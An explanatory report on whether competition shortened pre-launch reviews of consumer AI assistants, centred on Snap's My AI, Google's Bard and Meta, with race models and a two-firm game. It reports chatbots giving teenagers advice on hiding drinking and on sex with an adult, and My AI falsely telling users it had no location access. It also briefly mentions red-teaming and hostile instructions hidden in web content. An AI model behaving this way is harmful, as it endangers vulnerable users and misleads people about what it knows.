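# Competition and the review of AI assistants before launch on consumer platforms

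## What is checked before an AI assistant is launched

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Within a year Microsoft, Snap, Google and Meta had launched assistants, most of them inside search engines, messaging apps and social networks. An AI chatbot inside a service that people already use for something else is an *embedded assistant*. Many of its users came across it without looking for it, for example when they opened an app to message a friend.

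Critics hold that these firms, competing with one another, launched their assistants before they had checked them enough. The firms reply that they tested their products. Much of the disagreement is about which check people mean. A company can test a model thoroughly, hire people to attack it and document its handling of personal data without ever checking whether the finished assistant suits the people who will use it. Companies have various names for this last check. In this report, *context review* means any check, before launch, of whether an assistant is suitable for its particular users, setting and uses.

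### How context review differs from other tests

*Model evaluation* means testing what an AI model can do and how it responds, apart from any one product or group of users. Testers typically give the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, calls this the capability layer and adds two more, one for how people interact with a system and one for its effects on society. In the paper's example of false information, an evaluation can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether anyone is misled depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the product marks its output as machine-made.

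In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They may never think to ask what a child would sincerely ask. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore distinguishes scripted prompts and red-teaming from field testing, in which people use an application in realistic settings. In a pilot by NIST (2025), the three methods gave different results for the same product. On a risk scale with a maximum of 10, a chatbot for discussing television series without spoilers scored 2.29 with scripted prompts, 3.55 under red-teaming and 4.29 in field tests. A meal planner scored 6.30 with scripted prompts and 2.80 in field tests. The scale is experimental and the applications' subjects were trivial, but a firm that had relied on scripted prompts alone would have underestimated the television chatbot's risk in field tests.

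A *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) is the written risk assessment that UK and EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the required contents in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app Snapchat. A DPIA must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures against those risks. Under the ICO's guidance, it should also describe the context, including what people expect and existing public concerns. This makes a DPIA similar to a context review, but it is still about personal data, and a chatbot can give a child terrible advice even if the company handles the child's data properly.

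Many developers also publish a *safety framework*, which sets out the tests and safeguards a powerful model needs before the developer trains it further or releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that these frameworks vary in the risks they cover. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), from the US campaign group the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that Meta's framework covers dangers such as biological weapons but omits harm to children and to users' mental health.

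### One answer, two readers

A test of the text alone cannot distinguish an adult's question from a child's when both use the same words. An adult who types into a search box how to get rid of the smell of alcohol after a party gets housekeeping advice, such as airing the room, washing the soft furnishings and taking out the bottles. If a 13-year-old asks the same question in a chat pinned above their friends in a messaging app, that advice helps them hide drinking from their parents, and it arrives in the same place as advice from their friends. Similarly, candles and music are harmless, slightly trite suggestions for an adult who asks how to make a first sexual experience special. A 13-year-old who asks this needs a completely different response, and if the partner is an adult, the child is describing a crime.

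Testers got similar replies from My AI in early 2023. The Irish Times' *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot* (2023), an opinion column, describes how a Washington Post journalist posed as a 15-year-old planning a party and got tips on hiding the smell of cannabis and alcohol. The US senator Michael Bennet (2023), in a letter to five technology chief executives, described researchers who posed as a 13-year-old girl. My AI suggested ways to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man, and "setting the mood with candles or music" when she lost her virginity. Because the testers were adults posing as children, their exchanges show what My AI could produce, but not how many real children received similar replies.

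*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much context about the user changes an answer's safety rating. The study collected answers on health and money from three leading models of the time. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile attached. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles, which covered low, medium and high vulnerability. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user. The same answers fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, but held steady or rose slightly for the least vulnerable.

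The researchers also tested whether users could get safer answers by mentioning their circumstances. Adding one, three or five personal facts to the questions did not fully close the gap. The exact scores deserve little weight, since a machine did the rating and nobody validated it at scale against human experts. But the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

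### What a context review has to establish

Reviewers need to know who the users are, what they will expect, what data the assistant will receive, whether people can remove the assistant, and what happens when it makes a mistake. My AI is a useful example because the ICO published so much of its reasoning.

Reviewers cannot reliably predict the ages of an assistant's first users from the ages of the host app's users. By Snap's figures, people aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK, but about 35.5% of daily users of its chatbot, My AI, in the seven weeks when only paying subscribers had it. After Snap opened My AI to everyone, teenagers in this age group made up about 13% of that month's users.

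Expectations of an assistant depend on how it is presented. Fortune (2023) reported at launch that Snap had pinned the bot to the top of the chat tab, given it a "unique tone and personality", and offered it for gift ideas and recipes. Sternlicht (2023) described it as both a social companion and a storehouse of knowledge, which are two different products. A *companion chatbot* is one designed or used for friendship, emotional support or romance. The definition includes use as well as design because people may confide in a recipe helper if it appears alongside their friends' chats.

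Users also form beliefs about what an assistant knows. Fortune (2023) reported that April that My AI told users who asked for their location that it had no access to this information, and then gave some of them directions to the nearest McDonald's. According to the ICO, Snap did send the user's city to OpenAI with each query if the user had given the app access to location. It also sent earlier messages and whether the user was a minor. If a query suggested an interest in buying something, Snap also sent it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement for the reply.

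BGR's *You Have To Pay To Get Rid Of Snapchat's New My AI* found that only subscribers could remove My AI from the top of their chat list. Social Media Today later reported that Snap might unpin it for people who did not use it, though removing it still required a subscription. This affects a reviewer's assessment, because people who dislike or distrust an assistant they cannot remove keep seeing it.

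Snap checked replies against a list of forbidden terms and showed an error message when one matched. For certain sensitive queries, it showed vetted self-help material instead. Such a filter stops slurs, but it would probably have let through the advice about candles, since no word in it is objectionable. A review therefore has to settle in advance who reads complaints and who can withdraw a feature, and how quickly.

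### From prototype to launch approval

A product team first connects a model to an interface and writes standing instructions for it, on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. The team lists what could go wrong, has testers look for those problems, adds safeguards and tests again. *Launch approval* is the decision, by a named person or body, that the product may go to users. Microsoft describes this sequence for Browse with Copilot, a feature that performs tasks on websites. Staff mapped the risks, including those to privacy and from hostile instructions hidden in web content. They then tested the feature against realistic attacks, added layers of safeguards and launched it through a preview. Microsoft says it also has a central process for verifying, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks.

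Meta's procedure in early 2023 had a different emphasis, to judge by The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Staff answered questions about the risks of publicising their work, including how people could misinterpret it. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and compliance experts checked products against a 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission on user data. Much of this protects the company's reputation and legal position, and protects users only where their interests coincide with the company's.

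A company need not release an approved product to everyone at once. In a *staged release*, it gives the product to a small group first and widens access as it finds and fixes problems. *Iterative deployment*, which OpenAI has championed, is a broader policy of releasing successive systems early so that developers and society learn from real use. Its defenders argue that no laboratory test can replace use by the public. Their argument has some merit, since Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before launch often fail to predict behaviour in the real world. However, a staged release of an untested product still exposes the first users to its faults.

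A team facing a deadline can reduce testing in several ways. The simplest is to use fewer testers, and the team will probably first leave out those who are hardest to recruit, such as children. The team might also test an earlier version than the one it ships, and even small changes between versions can matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard tests. If a team gives its assistant a friendlier personality in the last week before launch, its earlier tests may not show how the released version behaves.

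Reviewers can also narrow the scope of a review, covering adults but not teenagers, or text but not speech. Snap added voice notes to My AI some months after launch, so a review of typed conversation would have needed an extension. An approver may also launch a product despite a recorded serious risk. This is not always a fault, since every product carries some risk and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The decision should be judged by whether the approver saw the warning and had a reason for overruling it.

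An outsider with the test plan and the version history could spot missing testers, an outdated version or a narrow scope, but an overruled warning may be recorded only in emails. Often the only public fact is how many days the review took, and outsiders can't detect any of these problems from that.

### Launches from 2022 to 2026

Microsoft launched its assistant 69 days after ChatGPT came out, and Snap launched its own 89 days after ChatGPT. The ICO records that Snap first considered a feature of this kind only in January 2023, so it went from idea to launch in about eight weeks at most.

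| Date | Product | Where users met it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Its own website |
| 7 February 2023 | Bing chat (Microsoft) | A search engine |
| 27 February 2023 | My AI (Snap) | Snapchat, for subscribers; for all users from 19 April |
| 21 March 2023 | Bard (Google) | Its own website, after an announcement on 6 February |
| September 2023 | Meta AI (Meta) | WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram |
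| November 2023 | Grok (xAI) | The social network X |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | A web browser that the system controls |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Inside ChatGPT |
| By 2026 | Browse with Copilot (Microsoft) | Websites, at first in a preview |

The last three products are *AI agents*, systems that take actions for a user, such as buying, sending or editing, instead of only answering. Microsoft now says agents need continuous oversight, not just one review before release, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK.

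### How far to trust the evidence

Almost everything known about these reviews comes from people with a stake in the answer. Regulators have the least stake, and they can compel disclosure. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for example, obtained Snap's internal assessments by formal notice. But regulators address narrow questions. The ICO decided whether Snap's revised data protection impact assessment met the legal requirements, and expressly made no finding on whether Snap was right about how people would use the chatbot. It accepted Snap's account of one disputed risk rating based partly on an executive's signed statement. Many figures are also redacted from the published text. A regulator's provisional findings call for even more caution because they precede the company's full reply, and in this case the ICO took no enforcement action.

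Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit are usually genuine, and their writers seldom expected outsiders to read them. But the side quoting them chose them, perhaps from many thousands of pages, and the claims in its complaint are only allegations until a court rules. Readers can't tell from an engineer's alarmed email whether a colleague soon fixed the fault. Leaked documents can be selective in the same way, and readers often know them only through other people's accounts. For example, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji rely on press accounts of a leaked Meta policy on chatbots and children, in an essay that campaigns for regulation. The policy's own wording is better evidence than their reading of Meta's motives.

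Anonymous employees can describe pressure that no document records. The Philadelphia Inquirer drew on six current and former staff of Google and Meta, some of them unnamed, and one said that colleagues at Meta had circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products. Six people are too few to represent two companies of that size, and employees who talk to reporters may well be unhappier than their colleagues. In the same article, a Meta research director said that the company wanted efficient reviews but put the right decisions first. The two statements can both be true, because staff can press for faster approval without the reviewers giving way.

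Company statements are strongest when they are specific or when a false one would carry a penalty. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These figures are good evidence that a procedure exists and that staff use it, but a reader would also need to know how long the reviews took and how many launches they stopped or delayed. In March 2023, Senator Bennet asked OpenAI, Snap, Google, Microsoft and Meta whether they had assessed the potential harm to younger users before release. He had received some replies by early May, and told Axios (2023) that they varied widely, starting from "We're thinking this through".

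## Three views of what competition did to review

People who have written about the launches of 2023 mostly agree that after ChatGPT succeeded, other companies hurried, and some of the assistants they launched gave answers that a careful reviewer would have wanted to stop. They disagree about the cause, and about whether the hurry was a mistake. The *racing view* is that rivalry led companies to cut their reviews, and users suffered as a result. The *early-release view* is that users are better off when companies release early and review faster, because real use reveals faults that no test finds. The *governance view* is that competition is mostly an excuse, since executives chose to launch and the reviewers who objected had no power to stop them. Hardly anybody holds one of these views in its pure form, and some witnesses supply evidence for two of them.

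### The racing view

Most of the testimony for the racing view comes from company staff. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. Shortly before Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, it asked employees to try it. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Google still launched Bard, calling it an experiment. According to the workers, the company had told staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who had become president of the Signal Foundation, said that "AI ethics has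 taken a back seat".

The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a New York Times report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to speed up its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. The proposal came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It is more direct evidence than bad answers, which alone do not show that anyone shortened a review.

Staff at Meta made a similar complaint two years later. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A former Meta executive told them that if this meant "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", it created higher risks, because the company would be less likely to prevent problems before they reached the world. An employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible". Allyn and Bond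 name competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one factor behind the change, along with a new preference at Meta for less restricted speech.

Public officials who take this side start from the harm to users, above all to children. According to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 11 chatbot and social media companies in August 2025. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, from the Tennessee Attorney General's Office, quotes their letter: "We wish you success in the race for AI dominance." The attorneys general then warned that any company that knowingly harmed children would answer for it. They also admitted that governments had acted too slowly over social media. Kwame Raoul, the attorney general of Illinois, said "Children are not guinea pigs" in a statement from his office.

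The word "knowingly" makes this warning weaker than it sounds. A company that skipped a context review could say it did not know how its assistant would answer a 13-year-old, so the warning would apply most strongly to companies that had done the review.

Utah's officials went further and sued Snap in June 2025. KSL's *Utah sues Snapchat for 'deceptive,' addictive features, saying the app harms children* reports the state's allegations that My AI "was not sufficiently tested before release" and that Snap did not tell users so. After many of the complaint's redactions were removed, the state said it exposed a "reckless" launch, in a release carried by Utah Policy as *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*. The complaint (Utah Division of Consumer Protection, 2025) gives examples of harm, including advice that matches what adults posing as children got from My AI in early 2023. That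 advice is good evidence of a fault that a context review should have caught, but weaker evidence of how many users were harmed.

### The race models behind it

The theory behind the racing view is a decade older than the launches. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0.

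A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. Giving up safety also slightly raises the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in *n* when *n* teams are equally matched. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

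With µ at 1 and two teams at full enmity, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could reach the bad outcome through a "ratchet effect", in which each team cuts its precautions a little, the others respond by cutting theirs, and this continues until no team gains from cutting further.

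Their most surprising result is that information can increase the risk. If the two hostile teams in the example learn their own capabilities, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to try to catch up. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind.

When µ is small, no team can get far ahead through skill, so the race depends on how much each team skimps on precautions. When µ is near zero, every team drops its precautions. The value of µ may have been small for some of the assistants of 2023, since Snap and Microsoft both relied on OpenAI's technology and neither could expect to have a much better model than the other.

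In other respects the model fits consumer assistants poorly. It has one race, one prize and one winner, whereas Google launched Bard six weeks after Microsoft launched Bing chat, and the two companies kept competing. In the model, a disaster also hurts the careless winner as much as everyone else. A chatbot's bad advice to a teenager hurts the teenager, and it hurts the company only if customers, courts or regulators hold it responsible. The stakes are far lower than in the model, but the company has less reason of its own to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified and suggest refinements, such as unequal enmity between teams and uncertain information about rivals.

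*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) comes closer to the situation of ordinary companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and the company summarised their warning about hurried development in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), three years before it released the chatbot that set off the hurry of 2023.

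Askell and colleagues begin with what companies give up to make their products safe. Testing takes money and time, and a cautious company may also have to limit a product's performance or abandon a profitable product. In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation still make it worthwhile to be careful. They think all three are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and often its developers can't either. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to another country.

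If a company has a rival and coming first is worth more than coming second, the company has more to lose by spending time on safety. Each company that speeds up also gives the others a reason to follow. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of care, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else.

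Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't race each other to sell untested pills. According to the paper, this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make them bear most of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures limit how far competition can lower safety standards. Competition does damage when companies can compete by shifting costs to people who can't see or can't refuse them. It isn't harmful in itself, and in a price war, according to the paper, it is plainly good for customers.

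### A game with two firms

A small game with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two firms are about to launch rival assistants, and each can either review its assistant first or skip the review and launch early. If they launch at the same time, each earns 5. If only one launches early, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. A firm that skips the review loses 2, for instance through repairs and bad publicity, and its users lose 4.

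| | Firm B reviews | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A reviews** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **Firm A skips** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B reviews, A gets 5 by reviewing and 6 by skipping (8 minus 2). If B skips, A gets 2 by reviewing and 3 by skipping (5 minus 2). A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. So both skip and each gets 3, though each would have got 5 if both had reviewed. Neither gains a lead, because they still launch together. Each firm's users lose 4, a loss that neither firm counts.

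Trust between the two firms would not help, because skipping review is better by 1 whatever the rival does. A would skip even if it were certain that B would review. If skipping cost a firm more than 3, reviewing would be the better choice whatever its rival did. At a cost of 4, for example, a firm would get 4 from skipping and 5 from reviewing if its rival reviewed, or 1 and 2 if its rival skipped. This would work even if the firm did not care about its users, provided that someone, such as a customer or a court, made it pay for enough of their losses.

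Trust does matter when the reward for launching early is smaller. Suppose that a sole early launcher earns 6 instead of 8, and that skipping review again costs 2. A now does better by reviewing if B reviews (5 against 4) and by skipping if B skips (3 against 2), so it should review if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Askell and colleagues list confidence in the other side as one of five conditions that favour cooperation. The other four concern payoffs. Cooperation is more likely when both sides gain a lot from it, when a company loses little by being careful alone, when it gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and when both lose heavily if neither takes care.

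The most important thing the game leaves out may be that companies launch products repeatedly. If B answers a skipped review by skipping its own reviews from then on, A gains 1 now and loses 2 at every later launch. Reviewing is then better for A if it values each launch more than a third as much as the one before. For this reason, Askell and colleagues say that single-round games make the problem look worse than it is. However, B has to notice that A skipped its review, and companies do not usually publish enough about their reviews for a rival to tell.

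Reputation has the same weakness. A firm known for careful products could earn more from them, but only if customers can tell careful products from careless ones before something goes wrong. The game also treats review as all or nothing, whereas a real company can do a partial review, or fail to check for a danger because it didn't foresee it.

Even the reward for being early is uncertain. A late entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes and knows more about what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that late movers often do better than first movers, and they say their own paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubt that companies care only about profit, and warn that treating them as if they did can be self-fulfilling. For example, an executive who is sure that every rival will cut corners has a reason to do it first.

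### The early-release view

OpenAI has made the fullest case for releasing early. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published a little over four months after it launched ChatGPT, the company wrote, "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." It said it used iterative deployment because, despite extensive testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. An earlier OpenAI post offered some evidence for this. After about two years of giving developers access to its models, the company had found that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. If that is typical, reviewers given more time before launch would have used some of that time to look for the wrong dangers.

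OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025, draws a general principle from this experience. The company says it used to expect powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap, so it made sense to treat each system with great caution, as in its early refusal to release GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. On this assumption, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The post adds that early release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

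Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the paper on cooperation and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its own history (Fortune, 2025). His objection matters because the post attributes the older caution to a mistaken theory. If the caution was reasonable at the time, the company needs a better defence for abandoning it than a change of theory.

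Some people at Google agreed with OpenAI's reasoning. Some workers in the Bloomberg investigation wanted new technology released to the public as soon as possible so that feedback could improve it, and some thought Google had checked Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" coming from OpenAI's pressure on Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not accept that the company had to choose between speed and care. He called building AI responsibly "the only race that really matters" in a May 2023 article quoted by PYMNTS.

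The argument from real use makes a strong case that companies learn from release. People ask an assistant things that no tester thinks of, and a company that waited for a complete list would never launch anything. But the argument doesn't show that a company would have learned less, or helped users less, if it had reviewed the product properly first. OpenAI itself says that it tests rigorously before release and works hard to prevent foreseeable risks. Most of the complaints about early assistants concern foreseeable risks. For example, a company could have predicted before launch that teenagers on a messaging app would ask about alcohol and sex.

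Newer methods also weaken the claim that only a live release can reveal how people will use a system. The Decoder describes a technique called Deployment Simulation, in which OpenAI's researchers run a new model on real, anonymised conversations before releasing it. In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the time and uncovered hidden misbehaviour. A company that already has a product on the market can therefore learn a lot about its next model without exposing anyone to it. The technique is less useful for a new kind of product. In January 2023, for example, Snap had no conversations between teenagers and a chatbot inside Snapchat on which to test a model.

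Meta's defence of speed is more about faster review than faster release. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Michel Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, argues that human review at Meta's scale was slow and repetitive. He writes that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours collecting information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, compares proposals with policies and laws, and flags problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases "AI is doing a first pass", and experts check its work and concentrate on new and difficult cases.

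Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook and now runs a technology policy firm, made the same point to Allyn and Bond. A company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, she said, "because humans can only do so much in a period of time". She added that people still have to act as a check on the automated systems.

An early warning is more useful than a late one because a design is easier to change before anyone has built it. Protti says the program delivers "dramatically better outcomes", but he gives no figures for the risks it caught or missed. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reply that a risk assessment depends on understanding who will use a product, in what setting, and whom it will affect, and that AI cannot judge such things accurately. That claim may be too sweeping, given how fast the technology improves.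 They also point out that an automated reviewer that applies a company's policies faithfully will apply the bad ones too, which will remain true even as models improve.

OpenAI argues hardest for early release, but it concedes some points to the other side in its own posts. In the 2023 post, it calls for effective governance of AI around the world "so no one cuts corners to get ahead", and evidently believes that a race can make companies careless. In the 2025 post, it accepts that some future models may be safe to release only to trusted users or in restricted settings.

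### The governance view

The governance view comes from people who worked in or near review teams and describe how little those teams could do, whether or not the company had a rival. Nobody in these accounts says outright that competition is an excuse.

The main argument for this view is the timing of events at Google. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the turning point for ethics work at the company came when it removed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the co-leads of its ethical AI team, in a dispute over research. Google pushed Gebru out in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT existed. One former employee who asked to work on fairness was discouraged so much that it affected a performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later worked at an institute Gebru founded, described the difficulty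 of the job: "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". Saying so slows a product down, and after 2021 Moorosi's colleagues wondered whether they could say it and keep their jobs.

Ethics reviewers at Google had little support from formal rules. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. Google required them for research papers, some of its cloud business's work, and sensitive subjects such as children and biometrics, but a team working on something else could often go ahead without one. Even when reviewers gave an opinion, others could set it aside. In March 2023, members of the team responsible for Google's AI principles submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready. According to people familiar with the matter, the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled it.

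Gennai gave a different account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided that a limited, experimental launch with more safeguards was appropriate. Her account clears her of having acted alone. It also supports the governance view at least as well as her critics' version does, because in it the reviewers only advised the people with products to launch, who made the decision.

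Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that Meta judges its product teams partly by how quickly they launch, and that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. When such teams assess their own products, he said, the exercise can become "box-checking". The two-firm game also leaves this problem out, because it treats each firm as a single player. Suppose skipping a review lowers the company's payoff by 4, enough to make reviewing the better choice for the company. A product team that gets the credit for an early launch while other departments deal with the consequences will ignore that loss. For the team, skipping yields 8 and reviewing 5 if the rival reviews, while skipping yields 5 and reviewing 2 if the rival skips. The team will therefore want to skip even when the company as a whole loses by it, and only a reviewer with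 real authority can stop it.

Reports on Meta suggest that its reviewers' authority has shrunk. Huang's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* reports that executives complained that reviews slowed launches. The company had imposed those reviews after well-known data breaches. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a later memo in which Protti wrote that, because of automation, "we don't need as many roles".

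Some warnings also seem to have come early enough for executives to act on them. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, reports that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote several documents about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They feared that it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. They wrote in about May 2022, roughly six months before the launch of ChatGPT and nine months before that of Bing chat. If these dates are right, Microsoft had time to consider the objections. Either it found them unconvincing or it decided that they should not stop the launch, and one can criticise that decision without referring to competition.

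The governance view doesn't explain why Google became less cautious when it did. Google's reviewers were also weak in 2021 and 2022, yet it didn't launch a chatbot in those years. Its employees described the company as wary of the technology, and one engineer recalled how hard it was even to get access to its most advanced models. Weak review may explain why nobody inside the company could make executives wait once they wanted to move faster. On that reading, the racing view and the governance view describe two parts of one process. A rival creates the pressure, and the company's own structure determines how much that pressure affects users. Whittaker's remarks to Bloomberg fit both views. She said ethics will not work unless companies place it above profit and growth, a choice Google could have made before it had a rival.

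### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that can be settled from documents, beginning with whether reviews became shorter, as the racing view assumes. Someone who favours early release can accept that they became shorter but deny that they became worse. OpenAI's head of safety systems did so when The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testing had fallen from months to days. On the governance view, the length of a review hardly matters if nobody has to act on the result.

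Where reviews did shrink, an executive who cites a rival may be giving the true reason or a convenient one. The best test is to compare the company's reviews before and after the rival's launch, and to look for other changes in the same months, such as layoffs or a new political climate.

Whether more time would have helped is a separate question. Another month of review helps only if the reviewers use it to look for the fault that would later hurt someone, and if the person approving the launch listens to them. The staff who called Bard a liar found its faults before the launch, in the time they had. A team that never thinks to test with a child's questions can go a year without finding a fault that such questions would reveal.

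Much of the case for early release depends on whether companies can repair faults later. A company can improve a filter for every user in a day, but it cannot withdraw advice that someone has already followed. How much harm a fault does before the company repairs it depends on how quickly the company hears of it and how serious the first cases are. Both will differ between a recipe helper and a companion for lonely teenagers.

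In the game, a company can't wait alone without loss, because a firm that reviews while its rival skips review gets 2 instead of 3. But this result depends on latecomers earning little. If users readily switch to a better assistant that arrives two months later, a careful company loses almost nothing by waiting, and an executive who says that competition left no choice is mistaken. If users stay with whichever assistant appeared first at the top of their chat list, the executive has a point, and a company would need its rivals, or the law, to hold everyone to the same standard.

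## Did reviews get shorter? Snapchat, Microsoft and OpenAI

Showing that companies shortened their reviews requires knowing how long reviews took before and after ChatGPT's release, and outsiders rarely know either figure. The best-documented case is Snap's My AI, because the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, made the company hand over its assessments. Figures exist for OpenAI models from different years, but most come from anonymous staff, and the figures may not measure the same thing. Microsoft reportedly began a test on the public before a safety board had approved it.

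### My AI's calendar

Snap began to consider a chatbot in January 2023. A senior executive later told the ICO, in a signed witness statement, that staff had settled the question of risk at a series of meetings from 22 to 24 February. Snap dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) Friday 24 February and launched My AI to paying subscribers on Monday 27 February. It dated a second version of the DPIA 13 April and opened My AI to all UK users on 19 April.

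Snap may have spent more than three days reviewing My AI. The meetings may have come at the end of weeks of work, and Snap told the ICO that its detailed privacy and risk assessments were in separate internal documents, which it called "Quips". The ICO has not published their dates. The only firm limit on the review's length is the roughly eight weeks between the idea and the launch. Any review of a finished version must have been much shorter, because Snap's engineers needed part of that time to build the product.

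Snap explained the timing in its fifth DPIA, writing that it had waited for the release of "ChatGPT 3.5" before considering such a feature, so that the technology had a reasonable prospect of working well and serving users' interests. That showed some caution about the model Snap bought, but a model that works well can still be unsuitable as a companion for a 13-year-old.

The seven weeks with subscribers look like a staged release. Snap told the ICO that it sometimes offers new features to subscribers first, to see how its most engaged users receive them. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), a summary of a lawsuit filed that November, quotes Snap describing this as a way to "test new features at scale". Starting with a small group makes sense if its members are less at risk than later users, but My AI's first users in the UK were far more likely to be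 teenagers than those who came later.

Such a stage is also useful only if the company acts on what it learns. The Washington Post published its tests with accounts posing as teenagers on 14 March, five weeks before Snap opened My AI to everyone. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection, Snap employees discussed the findings internally, but the public version of the state's complaint omits what they concluded. (The complaint also puts My AI's introduction in May 2023. The ICO worked from Snap's own correspondence, and its dates are the ones to use.)

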